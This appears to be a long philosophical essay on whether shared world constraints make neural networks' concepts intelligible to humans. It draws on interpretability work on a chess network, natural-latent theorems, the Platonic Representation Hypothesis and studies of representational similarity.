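# Are Shared World Constraints Enough to Make Machine Cognition Intelligible to Humans?

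## What does it mean for a machine's thinking to be intelligible?

Machine cognition is the processing that turns an artificial system's input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a chess position, into its output. In most current systems, this happens inside a neural network. The network learns its rules through training rather than having them written by hand, and the engineers who train it usually cannot say what those rules are. Interpretability is the study of a trained network's internals to find out what it represents and computes.

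Whether that study can succeed in general is partly a philosophical question. People and machines face the same physical world and many of the same problems. Some researchers infer from this that a capable machine must arrive at concepts people can understand. Others think a shared world still allows thinking that no person could ever follow. The first group's inference has more steps than it seems to, and we need some vocabulary to tell them apart.

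### Networks, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, each unit multiplies each input by its connection's weight, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Over many examples, training nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces a measure of error. The numbers the units produce for a given input are called the network's activations.

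Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, is a good example because its world is small and its results are easy to check. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies a version with 15 layers and 768 numbers per layer for each of the 64 squares, or about 49,000 activations per layer for a single position. The network outputs a probability for every legal move and a forecast of the game's result. The forecast is its evaluation of the position, roughly what a human player means by "White is winning". In match play, a search routine uses both outputs to explore continuations, though the network plays well without it.

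Interpretability researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether the king is in danger in a chess position. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers delete or overwrite part of the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

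Some fields use the word "representation" more strictly than others. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of strictness. In the loosest usage, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires that the system could use the information, and the strictest requires that it actually does. The strictest is the right one for questions of intelligibility, because a pattern that the computation doesn't use isn't part of the machine's thinking. In this usage, a representation is a pattern of activity inside a system that tracks something and that the system uses in its computation. Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees, it represents flies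 only if responding to a bee is in some sense a mistake.

A feature is a single component of a representation, often a direction in the space of activations (a fixed weighted mix of the numbers), that responds to one kind of thing. Single units are a poor place to look for features. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chess players to score, from 1 to 5, how consistently various components of another version of Leela responded. Individual units averaged 2.05. The researchers had also trained a stand-in for the same layers, with only a few elements active at a time, whose elements averaged 4.15. The features they extracted include one for the player's own pawns, one for squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank, and one that activates across the whole board when the network's evaluation is very favourable.

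The rook feature can be wrong, as the test requires. In one position, a black knight stood between a black rook and the pawn on h7, so the rook did not defend the pawn, and the feature was active on the knight's square but not on the pawn's. When Lin and colleagues copied the activation to h7, the probability that White's queen would take the pawn fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, as one would expect if the network now treated the pawn as defended.

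### Predicting, translating, explaining

The same position helps separate three things people mean when they say they understand a machine. Taking the h7 pawn with the queen is checkmate, but the network gave that move only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8% and barely ahead of a different queen capture at 26.1%.

The least demanding grade of intelligibility is being able to predict what the system will do. Anyone with a copy of the network can predict these percentages exactly by running it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a complete record of the arithmetic is always available and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. The record is nearly useless as an explanation, because it is as long as the computation and contains nothing a chess player would recognise. A good track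 record also supports prediction, just as people might come to trust an oracle that has often been right.

Translation puts the system's internal states into human terms. For example, Lin and colleagues labelled one feature "squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank." When the feature was active on a square, the label was correct 99.3% of the time, but the feature was active on only 23.8% of the squares that fit the label. They suspect that low figures like this occur because the network draws finer distinctions than their labels do. The label is therefore a decent translation, though probably a coarse one.

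Understanding why the system computes as it does requires still more. In this case, it means knowing why a strong chess network does not strongly favor a mate in one. Lin and colleagues traced this to a white pawn on g2 that seems unrelated to the mate. When they switched off the feature that registers this pawn, the probability of the mating move jumped to 90.6%. They followed the change through later features and concluded that the network had been overrating White's defensive needs.

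Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account of a network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's own. They borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about the machinery of a neural network, but they don't know the algorithm and often don't know the goal.

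Understanding part of the algorithm does not guarantee correct predictions, as a second finding about Leela shows. Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of chess puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. Earlier research had found a mechanism in Leela that looks ahead to future moves, and it was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers overrode it in favour of safer-looking moves. Someone who understood only the look-ahead mechanism, however well, would have mispredicted Leela's final move. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the late preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

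### The shared world and human data

Suppose that a feature in a machine resembles a human idea. There are two quite different ways in which this could have come about.

One way a machine's thinking could be intelligible to humans is through constraints that both face. Some come from the structure of the world, where solid objects block a camera's view of what is behind them just as they block an eye's. Others come from the demands of tasks, since anything that plays chess well has to deal with undefended pieces. Limited resources are also a shared constraint, since neither a brain nor a network can store every chess position it might meet.

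A network can also learn human categories from human data, meaning text, images and labels that people made or chose, whether or not the world's constraints alone would have led it to those categories. This influence is strong in large language models, which developers train mostly on human writing and then adjust using human instructions and preferences. When such a model has a feature for sarcasm, it is very hard to tell how much of that feature comes from the world's constraints and how much from human writing.

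Chess programs in the AlphaZero line learned by playing against themselves, with no human games to imitate. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes AlphaZero as an ideal independent test for this reason. But the test is not fully independent, because people invented chess and human input can also enter through the tools used to study the programs. To extract features, Lin and colleagues used stand-in models fitted to positions from games on Lichess, a website where people play. Sandmann and colleagues measured "king safety" with formulas that programmers had written by hand for a different engine.

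### Two overlapping sets of concepts

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, leaves out irrelevant detail, and can be passed from one agent to another. In the paper's example, a person or program that has grasped what a beak is can use the concept to pick out birds.

They picture what a machine knows and what humans know as two overlapping circles, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their definitions on the same picture. Let $C_M$ be the concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ the concepts people have. The overlap, $C_M \cap C_H$, contains the shared concepts, plausibly including the defended square. Some human concepts fall outside the machine's circle. For example, a chess network doesn't need the concept of rent. The most important region is $C_M \setminus C_H$, the concepts the machine uses and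 people lack.

That region consists of teachable concepts and alien concepts. People lack a teachable concept but can learn it with effort, examples or a good explanation. (Schut and colleagues also call a concept teachable if another AI program can learn it, which is a different test.) An alien concept matters to the machine's computation, but people could not grasp it even with help. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, a teachable concept is human-understandable but not human-understood, and an alien concept is neither.

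One successful lesson shows that a concept is teachable, but a failed lesson is only weak evidence that it is alien, because a better teacher or diagram might have worked. Calling a concept alien therefore requires an argument about what people could ever learn. Counting alien concepts also reveals little about how intelligible a machine is, because a network might contain many that hardly affect its behaviour, or a single one on which most of its decisions depend.

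### Locating a representation and saying what it means

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) starts instead from everything that a language model represents and uses, so it leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. It then separates what people can interpret from what it calls xeno-representations, which are distinctions for which no adequate human concept is available. The definition leaves open whether people could acquire the missing concept, so a xeno-representation might turn out to be teachable or alien.

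Their more important distinction is between locating a representation and saying what it means. Researchers have located a representation when they can reliably find it, measure when it is active, and change it with stable effects. They can do all this without knowing what it stands for. In one of their invented cases, an intervention makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". Researchers could measure that effect precisely and still not know what the model was representing.

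In Leela, the rook feature is number 7083 in the first layer. A researcher needs only that number and the recipe for computing the activation to find the feature, copy it to another square and record what happens. Calling the feature "rook coverage" is a further claim, which could be wrong even if the measurements are right. Lin and colleagues report other features that they can locate in the same way but still find hard to interpret. They suggest the cause might be opacity in the network itself, errors introduced by the stand-in, features that spread over several dimensions, or the limits of human insight into chess positions. An unlabelled feature is therefore far from proof of an alien concept.

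### The inference as a chain

Written out in full, the inference from a shared world to an intelligible machine has five links:

1. Shared constraints produce similar concepts in different systems.
2. Machines' concepts resemble human concepts as well as one another's.
3. The evidence picks out one translation between the machine's concepts and ours.
4. People can find that translation.
5. People can grasp the result.

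Shared constraints could fail to make machine thinking intelligible in two separate ways. First, they might not produce similar concepts. Two chess engines of equal strength, for example, might sort positions in unrelated ways, contrary to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that networks converge on a common picture of reality as they grow more capable. Second, all engines might converge on one way of sorting positions that no human player uses. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that agreement between models does not imply that people can interpret what they agree on.

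Even if a machine's concepts match ours, the evidence might not settle which corresponds to which. For example, "a square that an enemy rook defends" and "a square where a capture would invite a rook to recapture" could fit every recorded activation equally well. Philosophers know this difficulty from radical interpretation, the task of working out what a speaker believes and means from behaviour and surroundings alone. Alternatively, one correct translation might exist, but finding it could require a search too large for people to run. Or they might find that it has ten thousand conditions, more than anyone can hold in mind. The strong form of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a machine.

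If any step in the argument from shared constraints to intelligibility fails, the conclusion doesn't follow, but machines could still be intelligible for other reasons. People can be taught some concepts that no shared constraint led them to. A language model might also be easy to understand mainly because it learned from human writing.

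## Why would minds that share a world form the same concepts?

The idea that shared constraints produce similar concepts is older than today's neural networks. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1985), one of the founders of AI research, defended it for creatures from another planet, whose thinking human data could not have shaped. He argued that people should be able to converse with intelligent aliens who want to cooperate, because both sides will think in similar ways. He admitted at the start that "my arguments for this are very weak", but much of the later work makes two of his ideas more precise.

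### Limited resources and isolated ideas

Minsky's economics argument starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He thought any intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage these resources.

His case for objects is the most detailed. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A creature that remembered each scene as an unanalysed whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. Once it divides scenes into objects, some combinations of features recur and become predictable. The creature also needs less brain tissue, because it can use the same mental machinery on one part of a problem after another. His case for causes is similar. A creature can plan only if it can find parts of the world that mostly contain the effects of its actions.

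This is a decent argument that a mind needs some way of dividing scenes into recurring parts, but it doesn't show that all minds will divide them the same way. An animal that lives by smell might divide a meadow into scent trails and plumes, and gain all the efficiency that Minsky describes.

Minsky's sparseness argument is meant to close that gap. He claimed that some very simple ideas are isolated, in that anything resembling them is either identical to them or vastly more complicated. A mind that develops by trying simple things first will therefore find the same ideas as every other mind.

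Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They listed Turing machines, which are minimal computers that each follow a short table of rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky expected machines that count in a really different way to appear only much later in the list, and to be so complicated that any brain would find many of the ordinary kind first.

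Arithmetic does seem to be rigid in the way Minsky describes. If you try to build a number system without 4 and decide that 2 and 2 make 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and once you have repaired everything you have only renamed the numbers. If you instead declare that 139 and 145 are the same number, 6 becomes zero and 4 plus 5 becomes 3, so you can't use the system to count a flock of sheep. Minsky's explanation is that there are few short sets of rules, and each generates a huge number of consequences. If you alter one consequence slightly, there is usually no short set of rules that produces the altered version.

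I think the experiment offers only limited support for the claim about counting, and little for anything beyond it. It covered a few thousand programs in one formalism. Which programs count as short depends on the language they are written in, and the choice of language matters most for the very shortest. Minsky suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals are islands too, but he had no enumeration to show it. He also conceded that sparseness must fail somewhere, since complicated things allow many variations, and that introspection is a bad guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy only because complex brain machinery handles it. He allowed that the argument might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival and control of their surroundings.

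### Natural latents

Minsky looked for shared ideas among simple programs, while John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, looks for them in the physical world. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world itself makes certain summaries useful to many different minds, which would therefore learn them.

The standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. The gas has an enormous number of molecules, but anyone who measures the temperature of one small region knows it for every other region. Knowing the exact state of that region's molecules would add almost nothing to what they could predict about a distant region. Any mind that predicts one part of the gas from a distant part therefore has little besides temperature to track, whatever the mind is made of.

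Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this idea into a theorem. A latent is a quantity that a model infers rather than observes, such as the temperature behind a set of molecular motions. In the theorem's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same data, which has two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their models make the same predictions about the data but may explain it with different latents. The theorem addresses when Alice can be certain that her latent, $\Lambda$, can be worked out from Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

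The answer involves two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Once you know the latent, seeing one part tells you nothing more about the other. The other condition is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to recover the latent:

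$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. They assume that Bob's latent at least mediates, because otherwise his model would leave some connection in the data unexplained.

Translation works because fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's. Once Bob's latent is fixed, the two parts of the data are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are always equal, because both are Alice's latent. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his. If Bob's latent is also natural, the same argument shows that his is a function of hers, and each agent can translate the other's latent exactly.

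Alice's guarantee requires that each part alone determine her latent. For all she knows, Bob's latent is just a complete record of $X_1$, or of $X_2$, since either record would make the two parts independent, and the guarantee must hold in both cases.

For example, suppose a bent coin has an unknown bias, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Each batch also gives a good estimate of the bias, so redundancy holds approximately. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent. If Alice thinks about the bias and Bob thinks about the angle of the bend, Alice can get a good estimate of the bias from Bob's angle, as long as his angle accounts for everything the batches share.

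Wentworth and Lorell quantify "approximately" using a cruder quantity, the face that came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch can nearly always name it. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Almost all of it comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so coins with a bias between 0.47 and 0.53, about 6% of the total, leave close to a full bit of uncertainty. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which face came up more often.

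The coin example also shows how much depends on how the agents divide the data. If each flip counts as a part, redundancy fails badly, because one flip reveals almost nothing about the bias. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the division and on their predictions, which is a mild assumption for two people watching a coin but a much stronger one for two minds with different senses.

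There are other gaps between the theorem and the hypothesis. Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only when the two parts share some quantity that each of them fixes completely, and are otherwise independent. The guarantee also runs in only one direction, so Bob may have many other latents for which Alice has no counterpart. The theorem shows that a function from his latent to hers exists, but that function could be too long for anyone to write down. Wentworth and Lorell also offer a plausible but informal argument, which is not part of the proof, for why real minds would use natural latents at all. A system with limited bandwidth will tend to pass along the smallest summary that suffices, and a system with unreliable inputs will tend to track what it can recover from any of them.

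### Yudkowsky's alien ontology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, does not expect a shared world to give AIs and humans the same concepts. He has written that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether natural abstraction works. If it fails, a faithful translation of a human concept into the machine's terms might be too long to fit inside the machine. If it works, most human concepts have a translation of manageable length. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view, that it fails, a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

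In a reply in the comments, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons belong to the purely predictive side of the natural world. He expects more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand". Nothing in the environment is easy in itself, so a system with nothing like effort might lack this concept and might instead sort problems by how well each of several methods works on them. He also puts human values in this group.

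Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is little help with such concepts, because it covers only latents that account for data both agents observe. One commenter suggested that a system that has to predict people has reason to learn these concepts as facts about people, since it needs to model what people find easy and what they value. A defender of Yudkowsky could agree but reply that the machine might still use quite different concepts when it thinks about its own problems.

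### Many tasks, large networks and simple solutions

Minsky and Wentworth say little about how training shapes a network, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) addresses it. The paper proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and it suggests three pressures that could cause this.

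One factor that may push networks towards the same representations is the number of tasks they learn. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Another factor is capacity. Two small networks may learn different approximations because neither can express the best representation, whereas two large networks can both reach it. But a large network can also fit the same data in many more ways, which should make convergence less likely. Huh and colleagues respond that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data even without explicit regularization, and they conjecture that this bias gets stronger with size.

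The argument from tasks is weaker than it looks, because adding tasks can reduce the number of solutions without making them more similar. If extra tasks eliminate nine-tenths of the candidates in every region of the space, the rest are as scattered as before. The argument from capacity assumes that there is one best representation. Much of the case for shared concepts therefore depends on the bias to simplicity, which faces Minsky's problem that what is simple for a network may not be simple for a brain.

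Huh and colleagues also limit the hypothesis to systems that must do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and a car that follows lanes may have little in common. For a narrow purpose, a shortcut unrelated to the structure of reality may be more efficient than a faithful representation. They add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

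### Why two learners would end with the same similarities

Huh and colleagues also worked out what one family of learners would eventually learn. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events, $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ One learner sees each event as a picture, $x$, and another reads it as a caption, $y$. Both are contrastive learners, trained to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random.

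Take the picture learner. Let $P(x_a, x_b)$ be the probability that two pictures form a genuine pair, and let $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ be how often each occurs overall. A random pair then has probability $P(x_a)P(x_b)$. If a share $p$ of the training pairs are genuine, Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate of the log odds that a given pair is genuine:

$$\log\frac{p\,P(x_a,x_b)}{(1-p)\,P(x_a)P(x_b)} = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

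The first term on the right, $K(x_a,x_b)$, is the pointwise mutual information of the two pictures. It measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If each makes up 1% of observations, they would form 0.01% of pairs by chance. If they form 0.5% instead, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information is $\log 50$, or about 3.9. The last term is the same for every pair.

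The learner has to express these odds through its representation. It turns each picture into a vector, $f_X(x)$, and scores a pair by the dot product of the two vectors. Training pushes the score towards the best possible log odds, so a perfectly trained learner ends with

$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b) = K(x_a,x_b) + c_X$$

where $c_X$ is a constant. The full table of these dot products is called the kernel, and it records how similar the representation makes every pair of pictures. (Vectors can match the right-hand side exactly only if the pattern of co-occurrence is smooth enough, which Huh and colleagues state as a formal condition.)

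Everything so far concerns pictures alone. To get from pictures to events, Huh and colleagues assume that observation is one-to-one: each event produces exactly one picture, and no two events produce the same picture. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, so $K(x_a,x_b) = K(z_a,z_b)$. If captions are also one-to-one, the same reasoning applies to the caption learner, and

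$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b) - c_X = K(z_a,z_b) = f_Y(y_a)\cdot f_Y(y_b) - c_Y$$

So two learners trained on separate data end up with the same measure of similarity between any two events, apart from a constant. Their vectors can still differ, because rotating all of a learner's vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged.

Real observations rarely correspond one-to-one with states of the world. Suppose a night with a full moon and a night with no moon both get the caption "the sky at night". The caption learner has to give them the same vector, but the picture learner will separate them because the full moon tends to appear near brightly lit landscapes, so the two kernels no longer match. Similarly, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and it is hard to see how a picture could express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly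 holds only in the one-to-one case. They conjecture that the information two views share and the capacity of the networks limit how closely a poorer view of the world will align with a richer one.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested this idea on real colour data. It used pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly nearby colours in photographs are associated, and compared the result with how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. The match between pixels and text is striking, but the language result partly reflects human vision, because people wrote the text.

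Even if every assumption held, the learners might not have converged on reality. *Reality and Practice* accepts the formal argument but points out that the learners converge on a statistic about which observations occur together. The claim that an ideal reality lies behind those observations is added to the mathematics. The paper suggests another reading, drawn from Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which pictures and words line up because people use them together in shared activities, so learners would converge on something different if those activities changed.

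I find the formal point hard to dispute, and Huh and colleagues seem likely to agree, since they present their kernel as only one candidate for the shared representation. The kernel also leaves out much of what there is to know about a world. For instance, it is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish lightning followed by thunder from thunder followed by lightning, and a mind that plans needs to know which comes first.

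### What a capable agent has to know

A separate group of theorems, about planning, describes what an agent must have learned about its environment if it reliably achieves its goals. In an early result, Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with some fixed probability $P$. A goal is a series of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between several such series. The agent's chance of achieving any goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can compute an estimate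 $\hat{P}$ of each probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method works like a bet. Suppose a robot knows how to push a sticky door, and we want to estimate how likely the door is to open. We let the robot choose between pressing the left button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in a series of pushes, or pressing the right button and having it open more than $k$ times. A competent robot will choose whichever outcome is more likely. As we raise $k$, it eventually switches from right to left, and the switch shows roughly how often the door opens. Longer goals give more precise estimates. For a door that opens half the time and a robot that always does as well as possible, the formula bounds the error at 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and at 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps.

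The length of the goals is essential, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

Their proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions and reduced the number of goals at which the agent has to be competent. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required only good performance on average. He also showed that if two agents approach perfect performance on the same family of tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require, their memories will sort past experiences into exactly the same groups.

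This is probably the closest thing to a proof that shared constraints produce shared concepts, but it has two important limits. It applies only to agents that face the same tests, and people and machines often don't. It also shows only that each agent's memory states can be converted into the other's without loss, which Nayebi calls an invertible recoding. Such a recoding can still be unreadable, as an encrypted file is without its key.

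The same problem affects the model that Richens and colleagues extract. Their procedure gives a table of probabilities for states that the questioner has already named. This shows that the agent's choices contain the information in the table, but not that the agent consults such a table or divides the world into the same states. Richens and colleagues say they recover how the environment works rather than the agent's own picture of it.

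Two agents' internal models may also differ in more than their labels. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) treats a world model as a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and produces observations. Some of these machines behave identically even though no map between them even approximately preserves their structure. Models do converge on a common minimal form within certain classes, including predictive models, in which the previous state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, and linear models, whose states are vectors.

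A model can belong to a kind that converges and still be hard to interpret. Linear models may use negative "probabilities", which have no ordinary meaning. *AI in a vat* (2025) found a general trade-off between efficiency and interpretability in world models. The most efficient ones rely on these quasi-probabilities, so nobody can run them to generate sample futures and see what they predict. Minsky expected limited resources to make minds alike, but because of this trade-off they could also make minds opaque.

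### Interests and everyday things

All of these theorems tie what an agent knows to what its tasks require. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a robot that has to decide whether a drawer will open. The robot can ignore the texture of the wood, but it has to keep track of whether there is a latch. A robot that restores antique furniture would need to know the texture.

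Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models in Pieces* that agents in complex environments often succeed with a completely wrong model of anything irrelevant to their goals. They also prove that imperfect agents of the kind they study cannot stay within any fixed margin of the best possible performance on goals of every length. So even a very general agent will understand some parts of its world much better than others, and which parts depends on its goals.

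The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that there may be many equally accurate ways of dividing up the world, and that which one a mind adopts depends on its needs and how it is built. For example, nobody would form the concept of a pawn by looking at a small piece of carved wood without already knowing the game of chess. The essay predicts that advanced AI systems will invent many such special-purpose concepts in areas where people have none.

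The paper is more optimistic about concepts like dogs, tables and trees. Once a system can reliably recognize dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by relying on the features people use, so further progress should not make its concept of a dog stranger to people. The human concept of a dog has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks. Theoretical concepts are different because people keep replacing them with better ones, as they have in physics, which has changed enormously over the same period.

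In theoretical subjects, then, the need to fit the world could lead machines away from human concepts. If the truth about fundamental physics is very strange, a system that gets closer to it will think in less familiar terms than one that shares our mistakes. This prediction conflicts with Yudkowsky's guess about electrons, unless future physics still includes them.

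## Do independently trained networks represent the world alike?

If the pressures towards convergence are real, two independently trained networks should represent the same things in similar ways. Researchers can test this on machines alone. Most studies compare how each network arranges the same set of items, because activations can't be compared directly. One network may represent an item with 768 numbers and another with 3,200, and the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other.

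### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, the main measure that Huh and colleagues used, depends only on which items are close together. For each item $i$, one finds the $k$ closest other items in representation A and the $k$ closest in representation B, and works out what share of the two lists is the same. The score is the average of these shares over all $n$ items:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

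A score of 1 means the lists are identical for every item, and 0 means they never overlap. Suppose a vision model processes five photographs, a language model processes their captions, and $k$ is 2.

| Item | Closest two, vision model | Closest two, language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle on a lawn | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf in snow | beagle, fire engine | beagle, cat | 0.5 |
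| Cat in a kitchen | beagle, tomato | beagle, wolf | 0.5 |
| Tomato in a kitchen | fire engine, cat | cat, beagle | 0.5 |
| Fire engine in snow | tomato, wolf | cat, beagle | 0 |

The average is 0.5, which is not evidence that the representations are alike. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated representations would also score 0.5 on average. In general, the expected score by chance is $k/(n-1)$, because that is the probability that any given neighbour in one list also appears in the other.

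Huh and colleagues set $k$ at 10. They compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and also tested each model on 19 image classification tasks. The models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another than the weak models were. This fits the hypothesis, but the models also differed in design and training data. Seventeen were transformers, and the other 61 were convolutional networks, an older design, many of them trained on synthetic images. The strong models may have shared a design and a kind of training data as well as skill.

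More surprisingly, when Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, the language models that were better at predicting text tended to have higher scores with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that even the best pairs shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,023). Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

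Even a perfect score would not have isolated the effect of a shared world, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Some of the highest scores also came from CLIP, a vision model whose training data included captions.

### Similarity that comes from size

Larger models have more layers and more numbers per layer, and either can raise a similarity score even when the models' representations are not similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) works out how large this effect is and how to remove it.

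Width matters most for global measures, which use the similarities between all pairs of items. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two representations' full tables of similarities. Even unrelated representations have a CKA above zero, because some patterns match by accident. This chance level grows with the ratio of a layer's width to the number of items. In the comparison of vision and language models, which used 1,024 items, the ratio went as high as 8. The neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width.

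Depth affects how similar two models appear because nobody knows in advance which layers to compare. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances for a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. Deeper models therefore tend to look more alike, even if their layers contain only random numbers.

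Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a shuffling test. They keep the pictures in order and shuffle the captions, so that each picture now has the wrong caption, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Any similarity that remains must be accidental. After a few hundred shuffles, they take the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, $\tau$, and treat it as the new zero:

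$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, while a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after. Other global measures lost most of their trend too, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They also tried a version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances, and it showed no alignment after correction. So the models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how close the neighbours were. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

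### A denser collection asks a finer question

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection. A photograph of a car may have a bus and a motorcycle among its neighbours only because there are few other vehicles, and its caption may have the same neighbours for the same reason.

If the collection grows to millions, it will probably contain closer matches for both the photograph and its caption. The vision model may now put the photograph next to another car in the same pose, while the language model puts the caption next to one about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they no longer match. With $k$ fixed at 10, a larger collection therefore tests whether two models agree about small differences within a group, rather than whether they sort items into the same broad groups.

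Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, ran this test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. When the number of items increased from 1,024 to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. These scores are still far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree on neighbourhoods of every size.

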